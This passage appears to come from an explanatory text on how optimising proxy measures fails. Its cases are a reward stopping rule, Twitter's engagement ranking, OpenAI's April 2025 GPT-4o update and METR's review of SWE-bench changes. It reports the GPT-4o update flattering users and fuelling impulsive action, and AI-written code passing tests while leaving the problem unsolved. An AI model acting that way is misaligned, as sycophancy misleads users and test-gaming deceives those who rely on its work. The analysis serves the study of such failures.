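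They tested this on small simulated environments, including grids of at most 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 situations. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because they built each proxy by blending two randomly chosen reward functions. The fall is also measured from the peak, not from the starting level. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but its average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments, because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

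The rule would be difficult to apply to a large system because the exact calculation is not feasible even for moderately sized problems, and someone has to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from an expensive assessment of true value, such as expert judgement.

### Twitter's ranking of posts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender started from a random or chronological ranking, and an audit of Twitter (now X) used almost the same starting point. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the users about all of these tweets in random order.

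Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. The table gives the differences from the chronological feed in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference from the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expresses | +0.47 |
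| Anger that the reader feels | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader feels | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, as users judged it | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If true value is what users say they want to see, it rose slightly with engagement overall but fell below the baseline for political tweets. The theorem predicts a fall, but this one is small and limited to political tweets. If true value also includes how people regard their political opponents, there is a second loss. Neither loss brings true value close to its minimum. One likely reason is that people often engage with things they are also glad to have seen, so engagement carries some information about the omitted quality.

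The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Over the years, the algorithm had influenced whom people followed and what authors wrote, so it had already affected the recent tweets in the comparison. Milli and colleagues note that the long-run effect on content could therefore be larger than the one they measured. The effect on attitudes could be smaller, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant change in how people felt about the other side.

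Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new ranking thus left out a different goal, exposure to civil disagreement. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

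### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account by a developer of how a change in rewards may have gone wrong.

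OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

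A small change in weights can have this effect even if each signal is sensible. Suppose the primary signal adds 2 points for each unit of helpfulness and subtracts 1 for each unit of flattery, while the ratings add 1 point for helpfulness and 2 for flattery. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, each unit of flattery changes the total by 3w − 1 points. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 turns a loss of 0.4 points into a gain of 0.2. The reward for each unit of helpfulness falls slightly, from 1.8 to 1.6, so a developer who checked only helpfulness would notice little.

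In this case a quality did fall below its starting level, since the new version was more sycophantic than the earlier one. But the cause was probably underweighting, as in Cross and colleagues' examples, because the reward still contained a signal that discouraged flattery. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy and called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

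OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had just started using as a reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

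OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. The fix was quick because people could see the problem and the company still had the old model. A harm that no user noticed would have lasted longer. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The Labor Department had tried a similar change when it began counting employment at a later date, and centres then aimed for that date. OpenAI also promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, which is closer to the discretionary bonuses in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment.

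### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are a convenient performance measure for software, but they check only whether a program gives the right results, not whether other people can read it or whether it suits the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares tests with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took five AI models' solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

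Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. One reason was poor code quality, which the tests do not cover. But maintainers also found changes that broke other code or did not solve the problem at all, and the tests should have caught those.

The maintainers' judgements are also noisy. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted years before, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by 0.68. The models' success rate was about 35 points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. Around a third of the raw gap therefore reflected how strict or inconsistent reviewers are with anyone's code.

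The remaining gap shows that the tests overstated how useful the models were, not that quality fell. Success rose over time by both standards, though METR estimated that it rose about 10 points a year more slowly when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests. That estimate is fragile. The difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, if only the leading model at each date is counted, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' measure rose faster. Most of the improvement from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

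METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt at each problem, while human developers revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Evidence from projects in use comes closer to showing a loss of quality. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), which covers about 110,000 proposed changes to open-source software, reports that code by AI agents is associated with more *churn* over time than code by people. Churn is the share of code that developers soon change or delete. Agents and people may work on different kinds of projects, so this difference does not show that any project got worse. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research on projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. These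 projects sped up for a while, but their *technical debt*, the shortcuts that make later changes harder, rose from its starting level. A project that produces more code may accumulate more debt even if its standards stay the same, so debt per line of code would be a better test.

### More code than software

The same question about quantity arises when developers use AI tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they added agents that work independently.

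The gains shrink at stages closer to the finished product. Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. According to IT Brew, a technology news site, agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one adds little without more of the other. If output depends equally on both, and AI effort grows by 180% while human effort stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that output grows by about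 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%.

Commits rose more than releases in this study, but this does not show that developers diverted effort from releases to commits. Releases, the less visible part of the job, still rose, and the study used commits to measure the tools' effect, not to set anyone's pay. In the multitask model, people neglect a task because a reward draws their effort elsewhere, but a bottleneck can produce the same figures without such a reward. A manager who judged the tools by commits would still overestimate their effect on releases about sixfold.

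Some companies do turn such counts into targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would double engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by the number of *merged pull requests* (proposed code changes that it accepted) per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Earlier estimates of such tools' effects had ranged from a 19% slowdown among open-source developers to about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when engineers used the tools most.

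Merged pull requests are a better target than commits because someone has to approve each one. But an engineer can raise the count by splitting one change into two, and an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code adds nothing to the reviewer's own total. Review therefore competes with the rewarded task for time, while the extra code increases the need for review. The study's title suggests that reviewers could not keep up, but limited review capacity would explain that even if no engineer neglected reviewing to meet the target.

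The study's design cannot easily separate these explanations. It compares each engineer's monthly count before and after they started using AI with the counts of colleagues whose use did not change. Those colleagues worked under the same target, so the comparison estimates the effect of the tools, not the target.
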